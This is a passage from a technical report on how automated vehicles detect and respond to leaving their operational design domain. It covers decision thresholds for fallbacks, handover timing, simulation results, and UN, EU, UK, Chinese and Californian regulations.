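The paper also uses rules derived from simulated drives to refine the ODD's boundaries, and its example shows why people need to review such rules. For the same range of light, fog and sun angle, one rule places the car outside the ODD at speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another places it inside at speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour. At 60 km/h in dry weather, the two rules contradict each other.

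### A safety argument for trucks

None of these tests is enough to show that a vehicle will reliably detect when it leaves its ODD. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) set out the claims that such a demonstration would have to support. Their example is an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

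The main claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. This requires the truck to classify each ODD attribute correctly, in this case road type and snowfall, and then recognise from those values that it has left the ODD. The researchers added to their initial framework the claim that recognising an exit triggers the minimal risk manoeuvre. This claim matters because a monitor may not be connected to the vehicle's controls, as with the drone monitor, whose output did not reach the autopilot.

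The example illustrates how to build an argument and contains no test data. For road type, a developer would need evidence about map and positioning errors, especially where a motorway runs beside a local road. For snowfall, the developer would need to test the truck's detection against a reference instrument, by day and night and with snow on the sensors. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of heavy snowfalls, the truck would have to detect 299 independent ones without a miss, and multiple images from one storm would not count as independent snowfalls.

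Developers can test much of the exit-recognition claim in software by feeding in combinations of attribute values, including missing and outdated ones, and comparing each verdict with the written ODD. These tests check the logic but not the accuracy of the values it receives. If the truck classifies each of twelve attributes correctly 99% of the time, the developer can guarantee only that all twelve are correct at least 88% of the time. Developers therefore also need evidence about the combined error and about causes that affect several attributes at once.

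Loba and colleagues suggest tracking the share of heavy snowfalls that the trucks miss after deployment. If the share is too high, the developer might revise the assumptions behind the threshold, restrict the ODD or change the sensors. Because a truck cannot count the snowfalls it fails to detect, the operator would have to compare the truck's logs with records from roadside weather stations or have people review stored images, including those from trips on which the truck reported no snow.

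## Deciding what to do when membership is uncertain

A 2% chance of being outside the ODD may be ample reason to stop or far too little, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle is outside, given its measurements. The vehicle can drive on or start a fallback, which gives four possible losses:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
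| **Drive on** | 0 | $L$ |
| **Start a fallback** | $c$ | $m$ |

Driving on has an expected loss of $pL$, and a fallback has an expected loss of $(1-p)c + pm$. The fallback is better when $pL > (1-p)c + pm$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L - m}.$$

Suppose a needless fallback has a loss of 5, driving on outside the ODD has a loss of 1,000, and a fallback outside the ODD has a loss of 20. Fallback then has the lower expected loss when the probability of being outside the ODD exceeds 5/985, or about 0.5%. If stopping outside the ODD is dangerous and the loss from a fallback there is 600, the threshold rises to 5/405, or about 1.2%.

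In the earlier example, a car needs 150 m of visibility and estimates it with a standard error of 20 m. It should drive on only if the estimate is at least 201 m when $m$ is 20, or 195 m when $m$ is 600, so making the fallback thirty times as harmful lowers the required estimate by only 6 m. The threshold probability of being outside the domain rises steeply only when stopping is almost as bad as driving on. It is 9% when $m$ is 950 and 33% when $m$ is 990. If $m$ exceeds $L$, the car should never start the fallback.

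Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. It goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a treated one and 5 to an unneeded intervention, which means treating when the probability of disease is above 5.9%. It can be right to act as if the less probable state were true, as Elkan points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

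### Choosing the losses

Elkan also warns that all the losses must use the same baseline. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) add that the same harm must not enter both the probability and the loss. Suppose the loss from a crash is 100,000 and one in 100 episodes outside the ODD ends in a crash, so that $L$ is 1,000. If a developer replaces the domain monitor with software that predicts crashes, $p$ already includes that one-in-100 chance, so $L$ has to become 100,000 to avoid counting the chance twice.

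One value of $L$ rarely suits the whole ODD. A 2% chance that rain slightly exceeds its limit, with a loss of 50, adds 1 unit to the expected loss of driving on. A 0.1% chance of deep water, with a loss of 20,000, adds 20 units. If a fallback has a loss of about 5, the car should drive on when the risk is excess rain but stop when it is deep water, even though deep water is less likely.

*When and How Severely* (2026) found a similar difference in tests of vision-language driving models. The error in the planned path first exceeded its allowed limit at the same level of disturbance for stop signals and overtaking. But failures at stop signals were more often severe, so the paper recommends recording severity separately from this threshold and choosing a different response for each situation.

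### Treating "unknown" as outside

A monitor that checks a set of possible states against the ODD returns "inside" when the whole set lies inside, "outside" when none of it does, and "unknown" when only part of it does. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor with the same three kinds of answer for an observer with partial information. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves a corresponding result for checks on robot software, which is that after an "unknown", at least one system that fits the evidence meets the specification and at least one violates it. The evidence alone therefore cannot settle the question, but the vehicle still has to act. A common proposal is to treat "unknown" as outside.

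This amounts to acting on the upper bound of $p$. Suppose the vehicle knows only that $p$ lies between $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$. In the worst case, driving on has an expected loss of $p_{\text{high}}L$. If $m$ is larger than $c$, the worst case for the fallback is also at $p_{\text{high}}$, so a designer who wants the smaller worst-case loss chooses the fallback when

$$p_{\text{high}} > \frac{c}{c+L-m}.$$

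If the monitor returns "unknown" and gives no probability, $p_{\text{high}}$ is 1, and the vehicle starts a fallback whenever stopping is less harmful than continuing to drive outside the ODD.

The case for this rule is strongest when nobody has good data on $p$ and the harm is severe. Suppose $p$ could be anything from 0.1% to 3%. With an $m$ of 20, the fallback is at most 4 units worse than driving on, while driving on can be 25 units worse than the fallback. With an $m$ of 600, those figures are about 5 and 7, so the argument for stopping is much weaker.

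A less cautious designer could choose the action with the smaller maximum excess loss. This means comparing the threshold with the midpoint of the range for $p$ instead of its upper end. If $p$ lies between 0.1% and 0.7% and the threshold is 0.5%, the vehicle would fall back if the designer used the upper end, but not if the designer used the midpoint of 0.4%.

Treating "unknown" as outside is also less cautious when the monitor uses a narrower uncertainty range. With a 95% range, the monitor in the visibility example returns "inside" at 189 m and above, although the probability of being outside at 189 m is still about 2.5%, five times the threshold. The two methods agree if the monitor uses a 99% range, which leaves out about 0.5% at each end. A developer who adopts the rule without basing the range on the losses may get a car that stops often and still drives when the risk is too high.

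Treating "unknown" as outside the domain is a sensible default for a new city or a poorly understood hazard. Once an operator has enough data for calibrated probabilities, it is better to use them, because the car can then respond differently to a 1% chance of being outside than to a 60% chance.

### Objections to frequent fallbacks

At a threshold of 0.5%, about 196 of every 197 fallbacks that start exactly at the threshold are needless, so the system looks broken to passengers. The formula includes a penalty, $c$, for each needless fallback, but it assumes that this penalty stays the same however often they occur. People who get many false warnings may respond more slowly to the next one or stop using the system. If these effects raise $c$ from 5 to 20, the threshold rises to 2%.

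*Neues Paper*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. The institute proposes "dynamic safety management", in which the system assesses risk while it operates. This could avoid many needless stops, but only if the risk estimate is reliable in the conditions that made membership uncertain.

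A stopped vehicle can also harm people outside it by blocking traffic, as stalled Waymo cars did in San Francisco, or by delaying an ambulance. Call this extra harm $b$. It arises whether or not the vehicle was inside its ODD, so it adds to both $c$ and $m$, and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{c+b}{c+L-m}.$$

With $b = 45$, it rises from 0.5% to 5.1%. The right value of $b$ depends on the place. It might be close to zero in an empty car park and very large in front of a fire station. For a fleet, $b$ can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because traffic can get around one blocked lane more easily than ten.

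The most serious objection concerns fallbacks that begin when the sensors are already impaired. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that needs to stop outside its ODD as in an undefined state. It may stop safely, but that could be luck.

Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often a triggered minimal risk manoeuvre reaches a minimal risk condition. If a successful stop carries a loss of 10 units and a failed one a loss of 1,000, an $m$ of 20 corresponds to a success rate of about 99%, and an $m$ of 600 to about 40%. An operator would have to measure the rate in the conditions that trigger fallbacks, since success on dry roads is weak evidence of success in fog. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), which classifies driving behaviours, finds that existing benchmarks and simulators cover continuous driving well but handovers and fallbacks poorly.

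The objection is better read as an argument for acting earlier or choosing something other than an immediate stop. It doesn't show that a car should drive on as before, because even a 40% success rate raised the threshold only to 1.2%.

### Slowing down and widening gaps

*Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (2024) gives slowing down and switching to manual control as possible responses to a critical sensor failure. Adding a slower speed to the earlier example gives three actions:

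| Action | Loss inside | Loss outside | Best when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | Below 0.12% |
| Slow down | 1 | 200 | 0.12% to 2.2% |
| Stop | 5 | 20 | Above 2.2% |

If the loss from stopping outside the ODD is 600 instead of 20, stopping has a higher loss than slowing down both inside and outside the ODD, so slowing down is better at every value of $p$. The car should then drive slowly to a place where stopping is safer. A slow car on a fast motorway is also a hazard, so the losses for slowing down in the table would be higher there.

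Slowing down does not help immediately. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car whose following distance is safe in dry weather but too short in rain. To decide whether the car should drive on or stop, the institute proposes checking whether it can brake hard enough if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and how long it needs to become safe again.

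Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second and the automated car takes 0.5 seconds to react. If it can count on braking at $a$ and the vehicle ahead might brake at $a_f$, the safe gap is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v^2}{2a_f}.$$

On a dry road, with $a = 6$ and $a_f = 8$ m/s², the required gap is about 34 m. In rain, with values of 4 and 6, it is 52.5 m, so a car that was just far enough back is now 19 m too close. If the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop at that moment, the car would have to brake at 4.8 m/s², more than the 4 m/s² it can count on. But if the car slows by 2 metres per second at a gentle 1 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 37 m, and the car reaches it after about 2.6 seconds. Slowing down restores safety much faster than holding speed and waiting for the gap to grow.

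In simulations by Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022), reported in *Safety Implications of Runtime Adaptation to Changing Operating Conditions*, abruptly switching the values used to calculate the safe distance could create critical situations, while changing them gradually avoided violations of the safety model. However, a gradual change requires less distance during the transition than an abrupt switch would, and grip can fall at once when the road gets wet. The result supports gradual adaptation if the weather also changes gradually or the car starts adapting before the weather changes.

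*Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (Salvi, Weiß and colleagues, 2022) divides the ODD into small overlapping parts, and the car can belong partly to each. If it belongs 70% to "dry" and 30% to "wet", for example, it could use a following distance between the ones set for dry and wet roads. In simulations of a car following another through changing weather, this approach kept the car safe and allowed better performance. But a mixture of two settings, each safe in its own conditions, is not always safe. If the evidence is split between wet asphalt and black ice, a speed halfway between the safe speeds for each is too fast for ice.

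### Driving on in a smaller domain

A car with one weak sensor can also keep driving under tighter limits. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposed adjusting the ODD during the trip to match what the system can still do, and implemented this as a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. The 2018 conference paper *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* presents the same idea.

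*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes how the parts of this design work together. Health monitors check the subsystems, and a manager uses their results to work out the restricted domain. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is within that domain, and a supervisor selects the driving mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

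For example, if a fault cuts a car's detection range from 100 to 60 m, its highest safe speed falls to 86 km/h, as in the earlier fog example. The car could then continue on roads where that speed is acceptable instead of stopping at once.

Restricting the domain works well when the vehicle can identify what it has lost, as when a failed lidar sends a fault code, but less well when it cannot determine whether fog or dirt has shortened its sensor range, because the correct new limits depend on the cause. The restricted domain also needs its own monitor. If a car restricts itself to roads without ice but cannot detect ice, it still cannot determine whether it is inside its domain.

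A vehicle may already be outside the smaller domain when the restriction takes effect, for instance because it is driving too fast. It then needs a fallback that works with the remaining equipment. The 2020 paper on self-representation therefore argues that vehicles need both a way to adapt and a fallback.

Developers have to plan for uncertain membership before building the vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes three policies after a fault: normal driving, reduced driving and stopping only. Each policy depends on different sensors and actuators still working. A car with only enough backup equipment to stop cannot safely continue slowly, even if that is the result of applying the threshold rule.

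*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a method for generating a new controller when the vehicle meets conditions outside its original ODD. The method models the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, updates them with data, and looks for a controller that meets the safety requirements in that model. The guarantee depends on how accurate those probabilities are, and a vehicle that has just entered unfamiliar conditions will have little data from which to estimate them.

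### Checking further or asking a remote operator

Pauker and Kassirer's method has two thresholds, because a doctor can order a test before deciding on treatment. A vehicle can similarly wash a lens, brake briefly to test the road or ask a person. Suppose a check costs 0.5 units, detects 90% of cases outside the ODD and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases inside it. With the original losses, and if the check is too short to add noticeable risk, the best choices are:

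- drive on when $p$ is below 0.11%
- check when $p$ is between 0.11% and 3.9%
- start a fallback when $p$ is above 3.9%.

A useful check therefore replaces many of the fallbacks that a 0.5% threshold would trigger. In practice, "unknown" then means that the evidence is too weak to justify either action and that gathering more is worthwhile.

A remote operator can provide such a check. She may recognise a harmless puddle or a police roadblock that the software cannot classify. But if she looks through the vehicle's own cameras, fog that blocks them also blocks her view, so her answer is not independent evidence. Delay also matters if she drives the car remotely. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres during a 250-millisecond delay in the video or in her commands.

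Brettin and colleagues object to using remote operators wherever the ADS cannot drive. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and an operator guides it through. If the connection then fails, the ADS has to stop the car in conditions it was not designed for, and no other backup exists. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle has a dedicated system that can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection.

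In earlier proposals for a "free corridor", the operator keeps enough clear road ahead for the car to brake if the connection fails. This protects against obstacles in front but not against a driver following too closely. Under either approach, remote help can extend the range of conditions only to those in which the vehicle can stop safely on its own.

### Refusing to start

A parked car can refuse a trip without stopping in traffic. Deciding whether to start a trip also differs from deciding on the road because the car has to account for every condition it may meet on the way, and its monitor may still detect a problem later.

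Suppose that leaving the ODD during a trip carries a loss of 20 units if the monitor detects it and 1,000 if it doesn't, while refusing the trip carries a loss of 5. If the monitor detects 95% of exits, the average loss from an exit is $0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 69$, and the car should refuse the trip when the chance of an exit is above 5/69, or 7.2%. If the monitor detects only 80%, the average loss is 216 and the threshold falls to 2.3%, so an operator with a poor monitor should refuse more trips.

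Refusing a trip also creates risks that an operator may not see. A passenger who cannot get a ride in heavy rain may walk along an unlit road or drive while tired. The decision should account for these risks if the aim is to reduce total harm, not only harm involving the operator's vehicles.

### Margins and switching near a limit

A vehicle that waits until it reaches a limit starts its fallback too late, so it needs a margin. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of an estimate, $r$ the rate at which conditions are getting worse and $T$ the time that the fallback takes, a simple margin is

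$$M = z\sigma + rT.$$

Suppose an ODD requires 150 m of visibility, the standard error is 5 m, and visibility is falling by 1 m per second. With $z = 2$ and a ten-second fallback, the margin is $2 \times 5 + 1 \times 10 = 20$ m, so the car should start the fallback when measured visibility drops to 170 m.

A single threshold causes rapid switching when conditions stay close to it. If the threshold and the true visibility are both 170 m and the car makes an independent estimate every second, about half the estimates fall below the threshold, and the verdict changes about 30 times a minute. Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for leaving and resuming automated driving. In the next table, the car leaves below 170 m and resumes only at 190 m.

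| Estimate | One threshold at 170 m | Leave below 170 m, resume at 190 m |
|---|---|---|
| 182 m | On | On |
| 168 m | Off | Off |
| 173 m | On | Off |
| 167 m | Off | Off |
| 176 m | On | Off |
| 191 m | On | On |
| 185 m | On | On |

The single threshold produces four changes, compared with two for hysteresis. At a true visibility of 180 m, halfway between the two thresholds, the result under hysteresis changes only about 1.4 times a minute. However, after a fallback, automated driving stays off at 180 m even though the ODD permits it. Both thresholds should be on the safe side of the limit, because putting the lower one beyond it would delay the fallback.

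Smoothing the estimates also reduces switching, but it can hide short periods outside the ODD. Suppose the ODD requires at least 150 m of visibility, and visibility drops from 160 to 130 m for two seconds. A ten-second average falls only to 154 m, so the monitor never reports the violation. Brettin and colleagues point out that a vehicle near a limit, such as latency around 250 milliseconds or humidity around 90%, may cross it many times without detecting it.

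A vehicle that leaves its ODD for short periods without detecting it may drive normally throughout. The danger is that a fault forces it to stop during one of those periods. If it spends 1% of its time in them and has such a fault once in 10,000 hours, the two coincide once in a million hours. If the rain that takes it outside the ODD also makes the fault 20 times as likely, they coincide about once in 50,000 hours. Short crossings of a limit such as humidity are therefore tolerable only if they do not also make faults more likely.

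### Time budgets for handover and stopping

A Level 3 car has to allow for a user who does not respond. It needs enough time to confirm the problem, wait for the user and stop if she does nothing. At 30 metres per second, with half a second for confirmation, ten seconds for the user and braking at 2 m/s², this takes 25.5 seconds. The car travels 15 m, 300 m and 225 m in these stages, so it has to predict the limit of its operational design domain 540 m ahead to stop before reaching it. At 40 miles per hour, 270 m is enough. The ten seconds are an assumption, and regulations set their own handover times.

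A car that detects a fog bank only 80 m ahead has no time for an orderly handover, so it should immediately start slowing and alert the user.

*The Safety Shell* (2023), which describes an architecture for handling weaknesses in automated driving functions, measures safety by the time left before the vehicle can no longer avoid unreasonable risk. A manoeuvre that starts earlier can be gentler. A designer can require a minimum time or limit the manoeuvre to a share of the braking capacity, for example 25%.

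If a car can brake at 8 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes at least 56 m, not counting any delay. Braking at a quarter of that rate takes 225 m, so the car has to begin 5.6 seconds earlier. On a slippery road where it can manage only 3 m/s², the two distances are 150 and 600 m, and the gentler braking has to begin 15 seconds earlier. A fixed lead time that works on dry asphalt is therefore too short on snow, and a car that has overestimated the grip will start braking too late.

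### A simulated test of handover thresholds

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* tests rules of this kind in simulation. When the forecast probability of leaving the ODD passes the critical threshold, the system compares the expected value of automated and manual driving. It asks the driver to take over if manual driving is better. If automated driving is better, it makes an emergency stop, because conditions are still close to the design limits.

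The forecast might cover five seconds in half-second steps. According to the paper, it should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a buffer, so five seconds would be too short for a driver who needs ten.

The simulated car drives along a single straight lane with rocks and puddles. Hitting a rock costs 100 points and skidding costs 10, while faster driving and time in automated mode earn small rewards. An attentive driver responds to a takeover request in one time step, and a distracted one in three. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations on roads of 1,000 cells each, then repeated the test with different thresholds:

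| Threshold | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a rock ahead that raises an alarm | 15% | 25% |
| Probability of a puddle ahead that raises an alarm | 25% | 30% |
| Probability of driver distraction that ends manual driving | 75% | 50% |

The second test had substantially fewer skids and crashes, even though the system waited for stronger evidence before raising an alarm, because the car spent less time under manual control. In the first test, every crash happened while a distracted person was driving. Handing control to that person was an exit with a high $m$, and the first test's lower alarm thresholds caused more of these handovers.

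Average performance also depended on how often puddles appeared. As puddles became more common, performance first fell, because the system handed control to drivers more often and distracted drivers had more chances to make mistakes. Beyond a certain point, performance improved again because the system gave drivers control less often.

These results are evidence against handing over at the slightest doubt, but not against slowing down or stopping. They also depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The automated car detected every rock three cells ahead without error and reacted at once, while a distracted driver detected rocks only two cells ahead and did not notice puddles at all. Real fog would impair the automated system too. All three thresholds changed together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, so the simulation does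 not test whether thresholds calculated from $c$, $L$ and $m$ would do better.

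## What regulations require

The law often prescribes how a vehicle must respond when it leaves its operational design domain, so a developer cannot choose freely between driving on, slowing down and stopping. Most of these laws also require the vehicle to recognise that it has left the domain, but few specify how accurately or how quickly.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The newest rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

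No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object by 30 January 2027. It would then take effect immediately, except in countries that objected or gave notice that they won't apply it yet. GTR 26 is weaker. Under a separate 1998 agreement, each party should start a national process to adopt some or all of it, but a government that decides not to adopt it only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

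The requirements for ODD boundaries are based on guidelines that the World Forum endorsed in 2024. An ADS must recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, prevent activation unless the conditions are met, anticipate foreseeable exits from the ODD, and start a fallback when a condition is no longer met. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, adds that the ADS must give "immediate feedback" on whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded.

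What happens after an ODD exit depends partly on whether the feature relies on a fallback user. The rules call a feature that does ADSF-1 and one that does not ADSF-2. Paragraph 4.2.2.1.6 of the GTR requires an ADSF-1 system to keep checking that the user is awake and correctly seated. Either type may have to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a minimal risk condition. SAE International proposed guidance on paragraph 6.1.5.4.1 to clarify that both types must aim to stop in a safe location after an ODD exit, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on the vehicle rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

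The fallback text still has a gap for sudden exits that leave no time for a handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed amending paragraph 4.1.6.2 in September 2026 so that an ADSF-1 feature must go straight to a mitigated risk condition in such cases. They argued that the present wording could leave an unprepared person in control.

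Neither text sets a general standard for how well a vehicle must detect an exit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's delegate, presenting the drafts in March, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley likewise concludes that the GTR sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer therefore has to choose an acceptable miss rate and delay for its domain monitor and defend them in the safety case.

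An authority then audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses the safety case and may run its own tests. How it should do this is not fully settled. According to a British paper from September, some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of No. 185 have no matching assessment provision in section 8.

### What counts as operating outside the ODD

Governments are also drafting a guidance document that explains the two texts but adds no obligations. Its wording on operation outside the ODD changed after a compromise in one of the drafting groups. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the new wording uses "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", and "failure to meet the ODD conditions" instead of "violation".

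The first change matters for cars with several features, such as one for highways and another for parking, each with its own ODD. If the parking feature activates on a highway, it is outside its ODD, even though the car has another feature approved for that road. The second change removes the suggestion of fault, since a sudden storm can put a feature outside its ODD without any mistake by the manufacturer. The draft also joins its criteria with "or", so meeting one is enough.

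These definitions matter because manufacturers have to report such events after the vehicles go on sale. But a manufacturer that relies on the vehicle's own monitor will report only the exits the monitor detects, so a manufacturer with a poor monitor could report fewer exits than one with a good monitor.

In a proposal on Annex 3, SAE notes that the rules require a report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). On this reading, a car that stops in the only passable lane of a flooded street has completed its fallback. The drafting group deferred to the next phase of work the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision.

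The World Forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027. A working group on the second phase is due to deliver amendments by January 2029. Its topics include ODD descriptions and mitigated risk conditions.

### Regulation No. 157 and detection range

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is older and narrower. It covers Level 3 systems on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and Germany approved DRIVE PILOT under it. Its sensing requirements are the most specific of any of these laws.

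Paragraph 6.2.3 allows activation only if, among other things, the driver is available, the system has passed its self-check, and the environmental and infrastructural conditions allow operation. Under paragraph 5.4.1, the active system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand control back to the driver. The manufacturer declares these situations.

The timing of the takeover request depends on whether the event is planned. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted highway, paragraph 5.4.2.1 requires the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. Unless there is a severe failure, the minimum risk manoeuvre may not begin until ten seconds after the request (paragraph 5.4.4.1). The manoeuvre should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 95 km/h, the car travels 264 m in ten seconds and another 87 m while braking, so the request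 has to come about 350 m before the boundary.

Bad weather counts as an unplanned event, for which paragraph 5.4.2.2 requires the system to request that the driver take over "upon detection". The requirement therefore applies once the system detects the fog, not when the fog becomes detectable or visibility falls below the limit. A monitor that takes eight seconds to recognise fog can satisfy this paragraph as well as one that takes half a second.

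Regulation No. 157 does set a number for detection range. Under paragraph 7.1.1, the manufacturer declares how far ahead the system can detect, and the permitted top speed depends on it:

| Maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

For speeds in between, linear interpolation between neighbouring values in the full table gives the minimum, which is 82.5 m at 95 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a car can stop within that distance if it brakes at about 5 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need about 100 m to stop, or would have to slow to about 86 km/h to stop within 82.5 m.

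No system reaches its declared range in all conditions, so paragraph 7.1.3 of the regulation requires strategies to detect environmental conditions that shorten the range and to compensate for them, for example by refusing to activate, handing control back or slowing down. The manufacturer describes these strategies and the authority assesses them under Annex 4. The paragraph does not specify how large a loss of range the system must detect, or how soon.

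Paragraph 5.1.6 requires the system to continuously confirm its own performance, for example by confirming that it has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the vehicle started. This useful check requires evidence that the sensors work, so a lens that was dirty from the start could keep the system off. However, one distant detection at the start of a trip doesn't show how far the sensors can detect objects in fog an hour later.

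### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union has had its own rules for vehicles that need no driver since 2022. Point 3 of Annex II to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the ADS to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, determine whether it may activate, detect when a condition is no longer met, and anticipate leaving the ODD. The ADS must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches an ODD boundary. It must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings, and the manufacturer sets the limits. The Commission amended the regulation on 3 March 2026, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March.

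In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published guidance to help authorities apply these duties, covering how they should test vehicles and interpret the ODD (JRC, 2025). The centre prepared the guidance with a group of vehicle experts as the second addition to an interpretation document from 2024.

The 2022 text also suggests an overall safety target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. A developer can derive a target for the monitor from this. Suppose a vehicle enters dense fog once in 1,000 hours, and one missed exit in 100 kills someone. If $m$ is the share of exits the monitor misses, the death rate from missed fog is

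$$10^{-3} \times m \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}\,m \text{ per hour}.$$

A miss rate of 1% would use up the whole target. If only a tenth of the target were reserved for fog, the miss rate would have to be 0.1%. The regulation leaves this step to the manufacturer, including the two assumed rates.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets more general requirements. The test in section 1 is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the locations and circumstances intended for it. Under section 7, a person asked to take over must have enough time to prepare, and the vehicle must cope safely if she does not take over. The Act does not list a separate duty to detect an exit from the operational design domain, but a vehicle that kept driving in fog it could not handle would be very unlikely to pass the section 1 test. Regulations and each vehicle's authorisation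 are to supply the detail, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 system does not take over, the system must reach a minimum risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so, which is stricter than allowing every car to stop in its lane. China's delegate told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. A recommended Chinese standard from 2024 with the same number already tied activation to "operational design conditions", which include the state of the driver and the vehicle as well as the ODD.

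### California and the US federal position

California's deployment rules, in force since 2018, set the most absolute requirement. Under Section 228.06 of the state's motor-vehicle regulations, a manufacturer must disclose the ODD and certify that its vehicles cannot operate autonomously in areas outside it. The manufacturer must also list common conditions in which the vehicle cannot drive reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, and describe how the vehicle reacts to them. The DMV proposed a wide revision in April 2025, so later versions may word and number these duties differently.

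A manufacturer can honestly certify that a car will not activate outside a mapped area, because the car can measure its position well. No manufacturer can certify that a car will never activate on black ice, because every monitor misses some of it. An absolute rule against activation outside the operational design domain would, if taken literally, keep any car without a perfect ice detector off every road that might freeze. The rule could also be read as requiring only a reasonable design, but nobody has defined how good the detector must be under that reading.

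Federal law has no equivalent rule. NHTSA regulates the safety design and performance of vehicles, but its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. It can order a recall only after finding a defect or a breach of an existing standard. In July 2026 the agency began updating that guidance and invited comments until 31 July 2027. It listed 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. None is specifically about the ODD, although several would touch on it.

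| Rule | Must detect an exit | Must refuse activation outside | Next step | Proof | Accuracy or delay for detecting an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 185 and GTR 26 | Yes | Yes | Fallback to a user or a mitigated risk condition | Safety case, audit, tests, reports in service | Left to the safety case |
| UN No. 157 | Yes (5.4.1) | Yes (6.2.3) | Takeover request, then a stop | Audit and tests | Minimum detection range, but no time limit for recognising bad weather |
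| EU 2022/1426 | Yes (Annex II, point 3) | Yes | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Safety case, audit, tests | Only an indicative overall death rate |
| UK Act of 2024 | Implied (section 1) | Left to authorisation | Handover with enough time, or a safe response without one (section 7) | Authorisation before use | None in the Act |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Yes, under the 2024 standard | Yes, under the 2024 standard | Level 3: takeover request, then a minimum risk manoeuvre | Approval before sale | None in GlobalAutoRegs' summary |
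| California, section 228.06 | Implied | Yes | As the manufacturer describes | Manufacturer's certification and test data | None |
| US federal rules | No | No | Nothing specific | Self-certification to general vehicle standards | None |

### Whether the law should set an accuracy

People on different sides of the debate want measurable rules. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the GTR's comparison of a system with a "competent and careful human driver" is not enough without objective criteria. Without them, it argued, the agency could not check a manufacturer's claim, and a safety case could become a self-attestation that nobody reviews. It also asked for independent assessment. In its survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

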